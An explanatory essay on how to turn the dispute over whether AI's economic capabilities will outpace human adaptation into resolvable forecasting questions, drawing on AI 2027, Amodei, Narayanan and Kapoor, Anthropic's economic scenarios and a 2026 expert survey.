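# How to settle whether AI's economic capabilities will improve faster than people can adapt

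## The prediction in dispute

Since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) has gone from answering questions to doing paid work such as writing software, reviewing contracts and handling customer complaints. Forecasters disagree about how well people will cope. The disputed prediction is that AI's *economic capability*, the share of paid work it can do at a cost and quality matching a human's, will grow faster than firms, workers and institutions can adjust. *Human adaptation* means that firms adopt AI and reorganise around it, workers take on new tasks, find new jobs or retrain, and institutions such as courts and schools change their rules. People who accept the prediction hold the *fast-AI view*. Their opponents hold the *fast-adjustment view*, that adaptation keeps pace because AI spreads slowly, workers move to other work, or both.

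The prediction compares two speeds, so confirming it requires evidence about both. Suppose, hypothetically, that each year AI becomes able to do the work of another 3% of employees, and that 1.5% of employees can find new jobs on top of the usual turnover. If firms hand over a third of the work that AI could newly do, 1% of employees need a new job each year, and all of them find one. If firms hand over all of it, 3% need a new job each year but only half of them find one, which leaves 7.5% of the workforce without a job after five years. AI improves at the same speed in both cases. Slow adjustment alone would not confirm the prediction either, because even if only 0.5% of employees could find new jobs each year, that would be enough if AI's progress stalled.

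Slow adoption counts in favour of the fast-adjustment view, because the disputants mostly care about what happens to employees. If a law firm ignores a useful AI tool for ten years, the gap between what AI can do and what the firm uses it for grows, and the firm has in one sense failed to adapt. But its employees have had ten years in which nobody replaced them.

### From a new model to a worker's next job

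Several steps lie between an advance in AI and a change in somebody's employment, and each has its own delays. Take junior lawyers.

1. An AI developer trains a model with a new ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice. That is still some way from legal work: lawyers do not answer exam questions all day, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan remarks in a slide deck for the World Bank (Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*).
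2. A software company builds a product on the model, for instance a tool that sorts the documents in a lawsuit or drafts a brief. The company has to deal with the model's habit of inventing court cases, because a judge may throw out a brief that cites one, as Tawil notes in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.
3. A law firm adopts the tool. It decides which clients' files the tool may read and who answers for errors. Licensing rules limit which tasks it may hand over at all.
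4. Tasks change. First-year associates used to learn the trade on document review. Now the tool does the first pass and the associate checks it. Checking can eat up much of the gain: if the tool is right 99% of the time, somebody may still have to read everything to find the other 1%.
5. Jobs disappear or appear. The firm needs fewer associate hours per case. If lower prices bring in enough new cases, it hires as many associates as before. Tawil doubts that companies would go to court twice as often at half the price.
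6. Workers move. The law graduate who gets no offer looks for a post in compliance, say, or retrains, perhaps for lower pay. Telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation in the 1930s had trouble finding new ones.

People who hold the fast-AI view expect the steps leading to job loss to take months or a few years, and expect workers to take longer than that to move to other work. People who hold the fast-adjustment view expect either that adoption and reorganisation will be slow enough for many students to choose another career before the associate posts are gone, or that new posts will open about as fast as old ones close.

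### The fast-AI view

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) presents the most detailed case for fast AI as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 of the story, OpenBrain makes progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and by January 2027 three times as fast. In March 2027 it has a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any programming task its best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply, and it runs 200,000 copies at once. Research as a whole speeds up only fourfold, because programming is not the only thing that limits it. OpenBrain then uses the copies to build training exercises for the skills its AI still lacks, and during 2027 AI overtakes all humans at all tasks.

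Employment is a side matter in *AI 2027*. The first turmoil comes in late 2026, in the job market for junior software engineers, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. In the gentler of the two endings, most people live on a basic income by the end of 2029, according to Inference Magazine's review.

The prediction rests on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research and faster research produces better AI, while no similar loop shortens a paralegal's retraining. But the loop directly speeds up only the first step of the chain, the improvement of AI itself. Someone who fully accepts the loop still needs a reason to think that law firms and hospitals will adopt AI quickly. Even in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, purchasing rules slow the US Defense Department's integration of AI in late 2026.

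Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He argued that once an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) works about as well as an employee, managers would cut costs in stages. They would stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, then replace the people who remain. Competitors would do this at nearly the same time because they would all see the same savings. Amodei thought the economy could still grow 10% a year while 20% of people have no job.

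A January 2026 essay by Amodei, "The Adolescence of Technology", adds an argument about why displaced workers would have no other work to move into. As Tawil summarises it, earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people obvious things to do, such as loading and running the machines. AI has improved within a few years, threatens junior staff in many fields at once, and keeps getting better at the tasks it did badly, which workers might have specialised in. A weaver's child could take an office job, but if AI gets better at every kind of office work at once, the jobs that displaced office workers could most easily move to will be shrinking too. Amodei also relies on the research loop. In a passage of the essay that Lockwood reproduces, he estimates that AI that builds its own successor is perhaps one to two years away.

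Amodei's position has shifted back and forth since then. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained…* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, traces the changes. In May 2026 Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something when it becomes cheaper. He argued that if 90% of a job is automated, the remaining 10% can expand to fill everybody's day. In June he again suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

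### The fast-adjustment view

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not imply that AI is unimportant. Their restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), emphasizes the long chain of steps between a capability and its effects. It argues that AI has its effects when people deploy it, and that deployment faces limits unrelated to how capable the model is. They therefore expect transformation to take decades even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. Accordingly, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, they wrote that people should not join their side because of it, or leave if a breakthrough came the next day.

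They divide the chain into invention, innovation (turning a method into a product), adoption and diffusion (changes to organisations, laws and norms). Delays at the later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers learn from use. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on the essay, contrasts AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed about three hours of playing against itself to surpass every human chess player, while self-driving cars took two decades because each version had to be tested on real streets. Even when people adopt a technology quickly, they may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. And some institutions hardly change. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, though everybody can see the drawbacks.

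The two sides disagree directly about self-improving AI. In *AI 2027*, self-improvement drives the whole scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI cannot overcome external obstacles, such as a regulator or a customer's habits, by redesigning itself. They concede in a note that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

Radiology is their favourite case. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would clearly read scans better. Official projections now show the occupation growing for decades. Narayanan adds that nobody has explained this growth by identifying an ability in which radiologists beat AI, and he suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. Radiology is a good example of AI capability advancing without the expected job loss, but it is only one occupation, in a field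 with strict licensing and growing demand.

Many economists reach a similar conclusion from history. Drawing on the work of the economic historian Paul David, DeLong recounts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that the dynamo dates from the 1870s, but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around electric power. Early buyers replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old building, with its machines lined up along one drive shaft. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. The delay between when a technology can do something and when it is widely used is called the *diffusion lag*. Computers had one too. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson saw the same pattern in AI before chatbots arrived.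 According to the IMF (2025), these lags generally occur because the full benefit of such technologies requires a broad reorganisation of the economy.

Second Thoughts lists two replies that a believer in fast AI could give to the electrification analogy. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas electricity required new factories. And a few firms that ignore the usual caution may outcompete the rest, as Uber did with taxi companies. The analogy also has a gap that neither reply addresses. Productivity gains from electrification came late, but that does not show that workers did well once the change reached them. After the mechanised loom spread, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply.

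### Positions in between

Tawil sorts the debate into three camps. The *alarmed*, such as Amodei, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The *patient*, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect displacement to take several decades or longer. The *excited* expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. They include the investor Marc Andreessen, who trusts markets to create the jobs, and the economist David Autor, who thinks the jobs will come only if institutions steer AI towards uses that raise the value of human skill.

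The grouping is useful because it splits the fast-adjustment view in two. The patient think workers will have time to adapt. Many of the excited agree that AI will soon be very capable and that firms will use it, but expect displaced workers to find other work, because cheaper services leave customers with money to spend on other things and new kinds of firm appear. About 60% of Americans' jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. So the alarmed need to win two separate arguments, one with the patient over the pace of AI progress and adoption, and one with the excited over how many jobs AI creates and how soon.

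Part of the patient case has weakened within the year. To show that AI falls short on long and complex work, Tawil reports that the best system in March 2026 completed 4.17% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The patient now have to rely more on the arguments that AI is unreliable and that reorganisation is slow, which Narayanan and Kapoor's restated thesis already made.

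Could all three camps be right in turn? Tawil thinks so: the patient might be right until some breakthrough removes the obstacles, and then the alarmed or the excited. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of blends. In their view the two sides have different accounts of how technology changes society, and if they themselves are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale. (They have nonetheless worked with the authors of *AI 2027* on a joint statement of what both accept.)

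Views differ within Anthropic. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no significant effect on the US labour market, with unemployment at 4.2% in June, and that he expected no noticeable AI-driven rise over the following year. Lichtenberg notes one exception in McCrory's account, softer hiring of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. In September the company published three scenarios for 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) likens the mildest to the arrival of the internet and the middle one to the internet and electricity arriving together; the third has no precedent. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles normal economic growth. In the third scenario, where the economy grows 15.4% a year by 2030,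 unemployment reaches 11.9%. That is near the low end of the range Amodei warned of, and it requires growth that no economy has ever seen. The model leaves out recessions and financial crises, which could also raise unemployment, and Anthropic gives no probabilities for the three scenarios.

### What the forecasts mean and measure

A *probability forecast* gives the probability that an event will happen by a given date. If a forecaster gives 70% on a hundred questions, about seventy of the events should occur. A single event that fails to occur does not refute a 70% forecast, but a long run of them would. Amodei warned in 2025 that unemployment "could" reach 10–20%, without giving a probability, so his warning may have been correct even if the rate is still 5% in 2030.

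The date in *AI 2027* was its authors' *modal* year for human-level general AI, the single most likely one, as they have since explained. Their *medians*, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were somewhat later, and Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The median can be later than the mode because a forecaster who thinks 2027 is slightly more likely than any other year may still put most of the probability on later years.

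Lifland is also a *superforecaster*, someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments where everyone answers the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he ranked first in the forecasting initiative of RAND, a US research institute. Such a record is better evidence than a confident manner, but most tournament questions have concerned events some months away, and skill at those may carry over only partly to forecasting the economy of 2030.

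Three economic measures recur in the dispute. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year, and *GDP growth* is its yearly increase after inflation. *Total factor productivity* growth is the part of that increase which more labour or more capital (machines, buildings, software) does not explain. Economists usually calculate it as

$$g_{TFP} = g_Y - \alpha\, g_K - (1-\alpha)\, g_L,$$

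where $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, often about one third. If output grows 3%, capital 3% and labour 1%, total factor productivity grows 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. The distinction matters for AI because a boom in data centre construction raises GDP straight away, even if no office has yet learned to produce more with the same staff.

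Neither figure measures how workers are doing, so forecasters also use the unemployment rate and the *labour force participation rate*, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 60 are working and 4 are looking for work. Unemployment is 4 out of 64, or about 6%, and participation is 64%. If those four give up looking, unemployment drops to zero and participation falls to 60%. Workers whom AI permanently displaces may well stop looking, which would lower the unemployment rate without making them any better off.

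## Writing the dispute as questions that can be answered

The prediction that AI will improve faster than people can adapt has no number or date attached, so its supporters can always say that the damage is still to come, and its opponents can always point to workers who are doing well. A forecasting question prevents this with *resolution criteria*, written rules that fix in advance which data, on which date, will decide the answer. *Position* (Lee, 2026) argues that anyone predicting AI's effect on labour has to specify an outcome, a level of aggregation (a firm, an occupation, a country) and a time horizon. A question that people can bet on needs more detail than that.

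1. Choose a quantity. The US employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 is the share of that age group with a job. The age range leaves out most students and pensioners. And unlike the unemployment rate, it stays down when a displaced worker gives up looking.
2. Choose a threshold. The rate was 80.39% in August 2026, according to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (August)*. A threshold of 78% is 2.4 percentage points lower, or roughly three million people. At 80%, ordinary fluctuation could decide the answer. At 70%, hardly anyone would expect a yes, so a no would teach little.
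3. Choose a date. An average over the whole of 2030 is safer than a single month, because monthly survey figures jump about. For the same age group, FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate*, from a Federal Reserve database, shows participation at 83.9% in May 2026, 83.3% in June and 83.7% in September.
4. Name the data source. Here it is series LNS12300060, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of households, which *Employment-Population Ratio* traces back to 1948. The Bureau also surveys employers, and that survey counts jobs instead of people.
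5. Say what happens if the data change or go missing. On 4 December 2026 the Labor Department cut 78,000 jobs from its September and October counts, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports. Those counts come from employers. The household figures change less, but the Bureau re-estimates their seasonal adjustment every year. Months can also go missing: FRED has no participation figure for October 2025, and it left the 2025 average blank too.

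The finished question might read, "Will series LNS12300060 average below 78.0% over the months of 2030, using the figures published as of 1 March 2031 and leaving out up to two missing months?"

The question about AI is harder to write because no statistical office publishes the answer. A first version is "By 1 January 2030, will AI be able to do at least 40% of US paid work, weighted by wages, at a cost and quality that match a human's?" The date comes before the year in which employment is measured because AI that arrives in November 2030 could do little to change that year's average. The 40% threshold is demanding because paid work includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing care. If AI could do no physical work, it would need to do nearly two thirds of office and professional work to reach 40%.

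### Why one question is not enough

The two questions give four possible combinations of AI's speed and people's speed. The table applies only if nothing else, such as a recession, disturbs employment.

| | Fast adjustment | Slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI (40% of paid work or more) | Employment stays near 80% | Employment falls below 78% |
| Slow AI (less than 40%) | Employment stays near 80% | Employment stays near 80% |

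The fast-AI view predicts the top right cell. The fast-adjustment view predicts the top left cell if AI is fast. In the bottom row, employment looks the same whether people adjust quickly or slowly. Suppose AI stalls in 2027 and the employment rate averages 80.5% in 2030. That rate wouldn't show whether retraining schemes and new firms could have coped with mass automation, because few workers would have had to move. Steady employment is evidence of adaptation only if AI was by then capable of doing a large share of the work.

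The top left cell covers both versions of the fast-adjustment view, one in which firms adopt AI slowly and one in which workers who lose their jobs quickly find new ones. To tell them apart, we need to ask a third question: how much work do firms actually give to AI? Lee also distinguishes AI's capability from its actual use.

Asking only about employment can hide a disagreement completely. Say one forecaster gives a 75% chance that AI reaches the 40% mark, and a 20% chance that employment then falls below 78%. Another gives 20% and 75%. Both put the chance of the two happening together, the top right cell, at 15%. Leaving recessions aside, they would have no reason to bet against each other on employment, though they disagree about both AI and the economy. *Conditional forecasts*, which are forecasts of one thing assuming another happens, reveal this kind of disagreement. A 2026 expert survey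 uses them with slow, moderate and rapid AI scenarios.

### Job loss and job finding in one formula

The simplest model that contains both speeds follows people in and out of work. Each month a share $s$ of employed people lose their jobs and a share $f$ of unemployed people find one. If $u$ is the unemployment rate, then $s(1-u)$ of the labour force enters unemployment each month and $fu$ leaves it. The rate stops changing when the two flows are equal:

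$$s(1-u) = fu \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = \frac{s}{s+f}.$$

The figures below are illustrative. The last column converts unemployment into an employment rate, with participation held at 83.7%.

| Monthly job loss | Monthly job finding | Unemployment rate | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 28% | 5.1% | 79.4% |
| 2% | 28% | 6.7% | 78.1% |
| 1.5% | 20% | 7.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 20% | 9.1% | 76.1% |

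If monthly job loss in the US rose from 1.5% to 2% of workers, about 800,000 more people would lose their jobs each month, but the employment rate would stay just above the 78% threshold. For the rate to fall below it, people would also have to find jobs more slowly.

The patient camp expects $s$ to rise little. The excited camp accepts that $s$ may rise but expects $f$ to hold up, and the alarmed camp expects $s$ to rise and $f$ to fall.

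After a shock, unemployment closes a fraction $s+f$ of the distance to its new level each month. With $s$ at 2% and $f$ at 20%, it closes 22% a month, so only about 5% of the distance is left after a year. A single wave of layoffs in 2027 would therefore barely affect the 2030 average. Unemployment stays high only if layoffs continue or job finding stays slow.

That conclusion is too optimistic because the formula gives every unemployed person the same chance of finding work. A paralegal who has to become an electrician will take longer to find work than one who can move to another law firm.

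### The Anthropic Institute's model

The three scenarios that Anthropic published in September come from a model built around this difficulty. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into two groups. *Cognitive* occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62.4% of US workers, and AI can take over or assist with their tasks. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so it assumes that AI can't do either in other occupations, such as construction, until 2030. In normal times, 0.92% of employed people become unemployed each month and 23% of the unemployed find work. The formula above then gives an unemployment rate of 3.8%.

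The share of the economy's work that AI performs can be estimated by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of tasks that AI can affect. The second, called diffusion, is how often people use AI when they do those tasks. The estimates for mid-2026 are 14% and 10%, which imply that AI performs 1.4% of all work. The 14% comes from data on which work tasks people use Claude for, so it measures use more than ability, and it is described as conservative. The 10% starts from a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. That figure was lowered because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks, and not every time.

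Korinek and colleagues then assume a value of each number for 2030 and draw an S-shaped curve between the two dates. The pace of AI is therefore an input to their model, and a reader who expects faster progress has to change it. The same is true of any gains from self-improving AI, such as the research loop in *AI 2027*, which they note are in effect "hard-coded" in the productivity gains they assume.

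The effects on workers follow month by month.

1. AI automates some cognitive tasks, and firms need fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. New tasks for humans offset part of the loss in the two milder scenarios.
2. Cognitive pay moves towards the level at which everybody would keep a job, but it closes only half of the gap in a year. In the meantime firms do not replace people who quit, and they lay off the rest of the surplus.
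3. Other occupations need more workers, because a richer economy buys more of what they produce. They advertise only part of the shortfall each month: 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on the scenario.
4. Displaced workers look for jobs in both groups, but their search outside their old group is less effective.

The authors write the monthly chance that an unemployed cognitive worker finds a job as

$$f_C = h_C + \mu\, h_N,$$

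where $h_C$ and $h_N$ are hires per unit of search effort in the two groups and $\mu$ is the *search discount*. They estimate $\mu$ from survey data for 2010–19, when 19% of cognitive workers who found a job found it outside cognitive work, and 11% of other workers moved the opposite way. The odds are 0.23 and 0.12, and their geometric mean is 0.17. Searching in an unfamiliar kind of work was thus about a sixth as effective as searching in a familiar one. If AI dries up cognitive hiring, $h_C$ shrinks and $\mu$ matters much more.

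For the two more disruptive scenarios, the authors cut $\mu$ to 0.08 and 0.04. There is some evidence for a lower value, since only 10% of managers and professionals who found work crossed over, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. The authors also reason that crossing gets harder when many people try it at once. But AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to estimate $\mu$, so the 0.04 is an assumption.

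| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI's work done without a human | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
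| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

How would the running questions come out? If unemployment among people aged 25 to 54 rose in the same proportion as in the model, and participation held steady, their employment rate at the start of 2030 would be about 80.3%, 79.7% and 73.6%. Only the extreme scenario takes employment below 78%, and only there does AI reach 40% of paid work. It belongs in the top right cell of the two-by-two table and the other two belong in the bottom row. (With a threshold of 25% for AI, the substantial scenario would move to the top left and count in favour of fast adjustment. Much depends on where the question's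 author draws the line.)

None of the three scenarios combines the extreme pace of AI with easy adjustment, as the excited camp expects. As AI gets faster from one scenario to the next, Korinek and colleagues also make adjustment harder for displaced workers by assuming less new work and a steeper search discount. Only the speed of advertising jobs changes in workers' favour. The scenarios therefore cannot show how much of the 11.9% unemployment comes from fast AI and how much from slow adjustment. The online version lets users set the numbers separately. To see which side of the dispute the model supports, a good first run would combine the extreme pace with a search discount of 0.17. Even then, about 13% of all US workers would have to leave cognitive jobs in three and a half years.

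The paper also runs the model on the public's expectations, using its August 2026 survey of 10,980 US adults. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40% of what it can do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. For the 3,259 people who answered every question, the model's median result was 4.6% unemployment, with half of the results between 4% and 6%. So in this model, the beliefs of many people who expect very capable AI imply only mild unemployment.

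Two robustness checks each change one number. The first varies how easily the economy can add capital such as data centres. In the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 ranges from 9.2% below its no-AI level, when capital is scarce, to 30.1% above it, when capital is unlimited at the current return. The second varies how quickly cognitive pay adjusts. If pay adjusts at once, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario is 2.6%, but their wage is 42.2% below its no-AI level. If pay takes seven years to adjust halfway, their wage is 2.8% above its no-AI level, but 24.0% of them are unemployed.

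The second check matters more for writing questions. With fully flexible pay, the employment question resolves "no" in the extreme scenario, which counts in favor of the fast-adjustment view even though more than half of the workforce earns far less than it would have without AI. A companion question about cognitive workers' pay would capture this loss. Neither check varies the search discount on its own, although that number is closest to what the two sides disagree about.

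Other modeling choices could push projected unemployment in either direction. Besides recessions, the model leaves out any shortage of demand. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that people who lose their income would normally spend less, which would eliminate more jobs. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, and that some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss double-digit growth within the next decade. According to Nolan, Moll thinks it would require, among other things, that automation spread far faster than it ever has and that people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.

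The choice of date also matters, because the three scenarios differ little until after 2027. An employment question that resolves in 2027 would have nearly the same answer in all of them. Korinek and colleagues write that none of the three can be ruled out today.

### Traps in the wording

The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 stayed below 78% for years after the 2008 financial crisis, for reasons unrelated to AI. An ordinary recession in 2029 could do the same, and the question would then resolve in favor of the fast-AI view even though AI wasn't the cause. Cancelling the question if a recession occurs would prevent this, but it would also exclude a recession caused by AI. For example, AI could lead firms to lay off a tenth of their office staff, and shops could then lose customers. The fast-AI view predicts this kind of recession, so the question should count it.

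It seems better to keep the question and add one about who is unemployed. In Korinek and colleagues' calibration, the unemployment rate in normal times is 2.9% for cognitive workers and 5.4% for everyone else. Ordinary recessions hit builders and factory workers hard. In the extreme scenario, unemployment rises sharply among cognitive workers and falls among everyone else. Asking whether cognitive workers will have the higher unemployment rate in 2030 would therefore help distinguish an AI shock from an ordinary recession.

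People who leave the labour force cause a different problem. In November 2026 the US lost 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because 178,000 people left the workforce that month. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the workforce shrank by a million over the year. One economist in the article called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and another called it "shockingly weak". Gould notes in *A weakening labor market* that the share of the population in work did not change, so a question about that share would have avoided the confusion.

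Still, the employment rate does not show why people stop working. If participation among people aged 25 to 54 fell from 83.7% to 81%, the running question would resolve yes even if unemployment stayed at 4%. Some of those people might be displaced accountants who had given up looking for work. Others might be parents who stayed at home because the family's AI shares had done well, and it would be odd to count them as failures of adaptation. A companion question could help separate the two groups by using the household survey, which asks people outside the labour force whether they want a job. Korinek and colleagues' model cannot help separate them, because every displaced worker in it keeps looking for work. The employment rate can also hide failures of adaptation, because the survey counts anyone who did an hour of paid work in the week as employed, including a former lawyer who now works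 only on Saturdays, delivering parcels.

Questions about capability usually need a panel of judges, and a panel can go wrong in more ways than a statistical series. "Can AI do 40% of paid work?" doesn't specify whether AI has to match the average professional or the best one, whether a human may correct its mistakes, or who pays for the checking. If judges settle these points in 2030, they will know which side each answer helps.

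Judges may also infer what AI can do from the labour market. A judge who sees that law firms still employ paralegals may conclude that AI cannot do paralegal work. By that reasoning, AI would count as capable only after it had displaced people, so the top left cell of the table would always be empty and the two questions would no longer measure two different speeds.

A more reliable version of the question specifies the test now. The organisers draw tasks at random from all paid work, in proportion to wages, and keep them secret. In late 2029 they give each task to an AI system and to a working professional, with a spending limit equal to the professional's fee. Judges then compare the two results without knowing which is which, under rules set in advance for how many judges must agree and what happens if they do not. The sample has to be large because with 100 tasks the margin of error is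 about ten percentage points, so a true share of 45% could come out as 38%. With 1,000 tasks the margin is about three points. Such a test would be expensive, and some work, such as managing a team for a year, cannot be tested this way. The criteria have to state whether such work counts as something AI cannot do or is excluded from the total, since that choice alone could move the result across the 40% threshold.

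## Whether the disagreement is about AI or about the economy

A test of AI on a thousand randomly drawn tasks would help only people who disagree about AI. Two forecasters who both expect AI to pass the 40% mark could accept every judge's verdict and still expect different employment rates. They would learn more from data on how much work firms hand over to AI and how quickly displaced workers find other work. Knowing whether the two sides disagree about how fast AI will improve or how fast people will adapt would therefore be useful before anyone pays for evidence.

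Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts two of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, output grows 18% a year.

### The case that it is about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) complained in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that most academic forecasters effectively assume AI will get no better than it already is. If so, the low forecasts estimate what today's AI would do to the economy, while the high ones estimate what an AI that can do every job would do. The two sides may still agree on how a given level of AI capability would affect the economy.

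Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve of them lie between roughly 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points, with Goldman Sachs at 1.5. The other two come from models in which AI can eventually do all work: Korinek and Suh's, at 18 points, and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, at 30. (Some of the estimates are for productivity and others for GDP, which matters little when the gap is this wide.)

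Korinek contributed to both groups of estimates, and his differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about AI, which is probably the best evidence for Cunningham's view. In 2023 Korinek, Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. Cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, so output rises 18% over ten years, or about 1.8 points a year. They added another point for faster innovation, for a total of 2.8. A year later Korinek and Suh assumed that AI takes over every task within 20 years, and got growth of 18% a year.

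However, the assumption that "AI takes over every task" covers both what AI can do and whether people use it. A critic who thinks hospitals would wait thirty years to use such an AI could accept everything Korinek and Suh suppose about the technology and still reject their growth rate. So the comparison cannot separate beliefs about what AI can do from beliefs about its adoption.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, fit Cunningham's view less well. In October 2025 its forecasters expected AI to progress rapidly but economic variables to stay relatively flat. If the same people gave both answers, they may doubt that capable AI will change the economy much. Cunningham points out that they may instead be unsure about AI or disagree with each other. Medians make these explanations hard to distinguish. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that labor force participation among people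 aged 25 to 54 falls from 84% to 60% may still report a median close to 84%. Forecasts of the economy that are conditional on AI progress avoid this problem.

### A survey that asks both questions

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected such forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents needed eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts the organisers contacted, only about 3% finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and continent.

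Everyone gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- In the *slow* scenario, AI assists people. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the *moderate* scenario, it handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis drive anywhere a human can.
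- In the *rapid* scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outdoes every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and it shortens years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

An AI ability counts in the scenarios only if it is as cheap and reliable as a human's, so they describe something close to economic capability. The organisers reminded respondents that regulation or social norms might delay the use of such abilities.

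The average economist gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, giving 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid. Economists and AI experts (the company and policy groups combined) hardly differed, giving moderate or rapid progress a total of 61% and 62% respectively, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper.

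Respondents then forecast the economy overall, taking into account their uncertainty about AI, and again under each scenario. The medians below are for their overall forecasts and their forecasts under rapid AI. The participation rate covers everyone aged 16 and over, and was 62.6% in early 2025.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
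| The same with rapid AI | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same with rapid AI | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same with rapid AI | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

When asked to imagine a rapid scenario, in which AI beats people at most tasks for the same money or less, the median economist raised their growth forecast by only about one percentage point and expected just 6% unemployment in 2030. Someone who accepts that scenario and expects 3.5% growth disagrees about the economy with Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15.4%.

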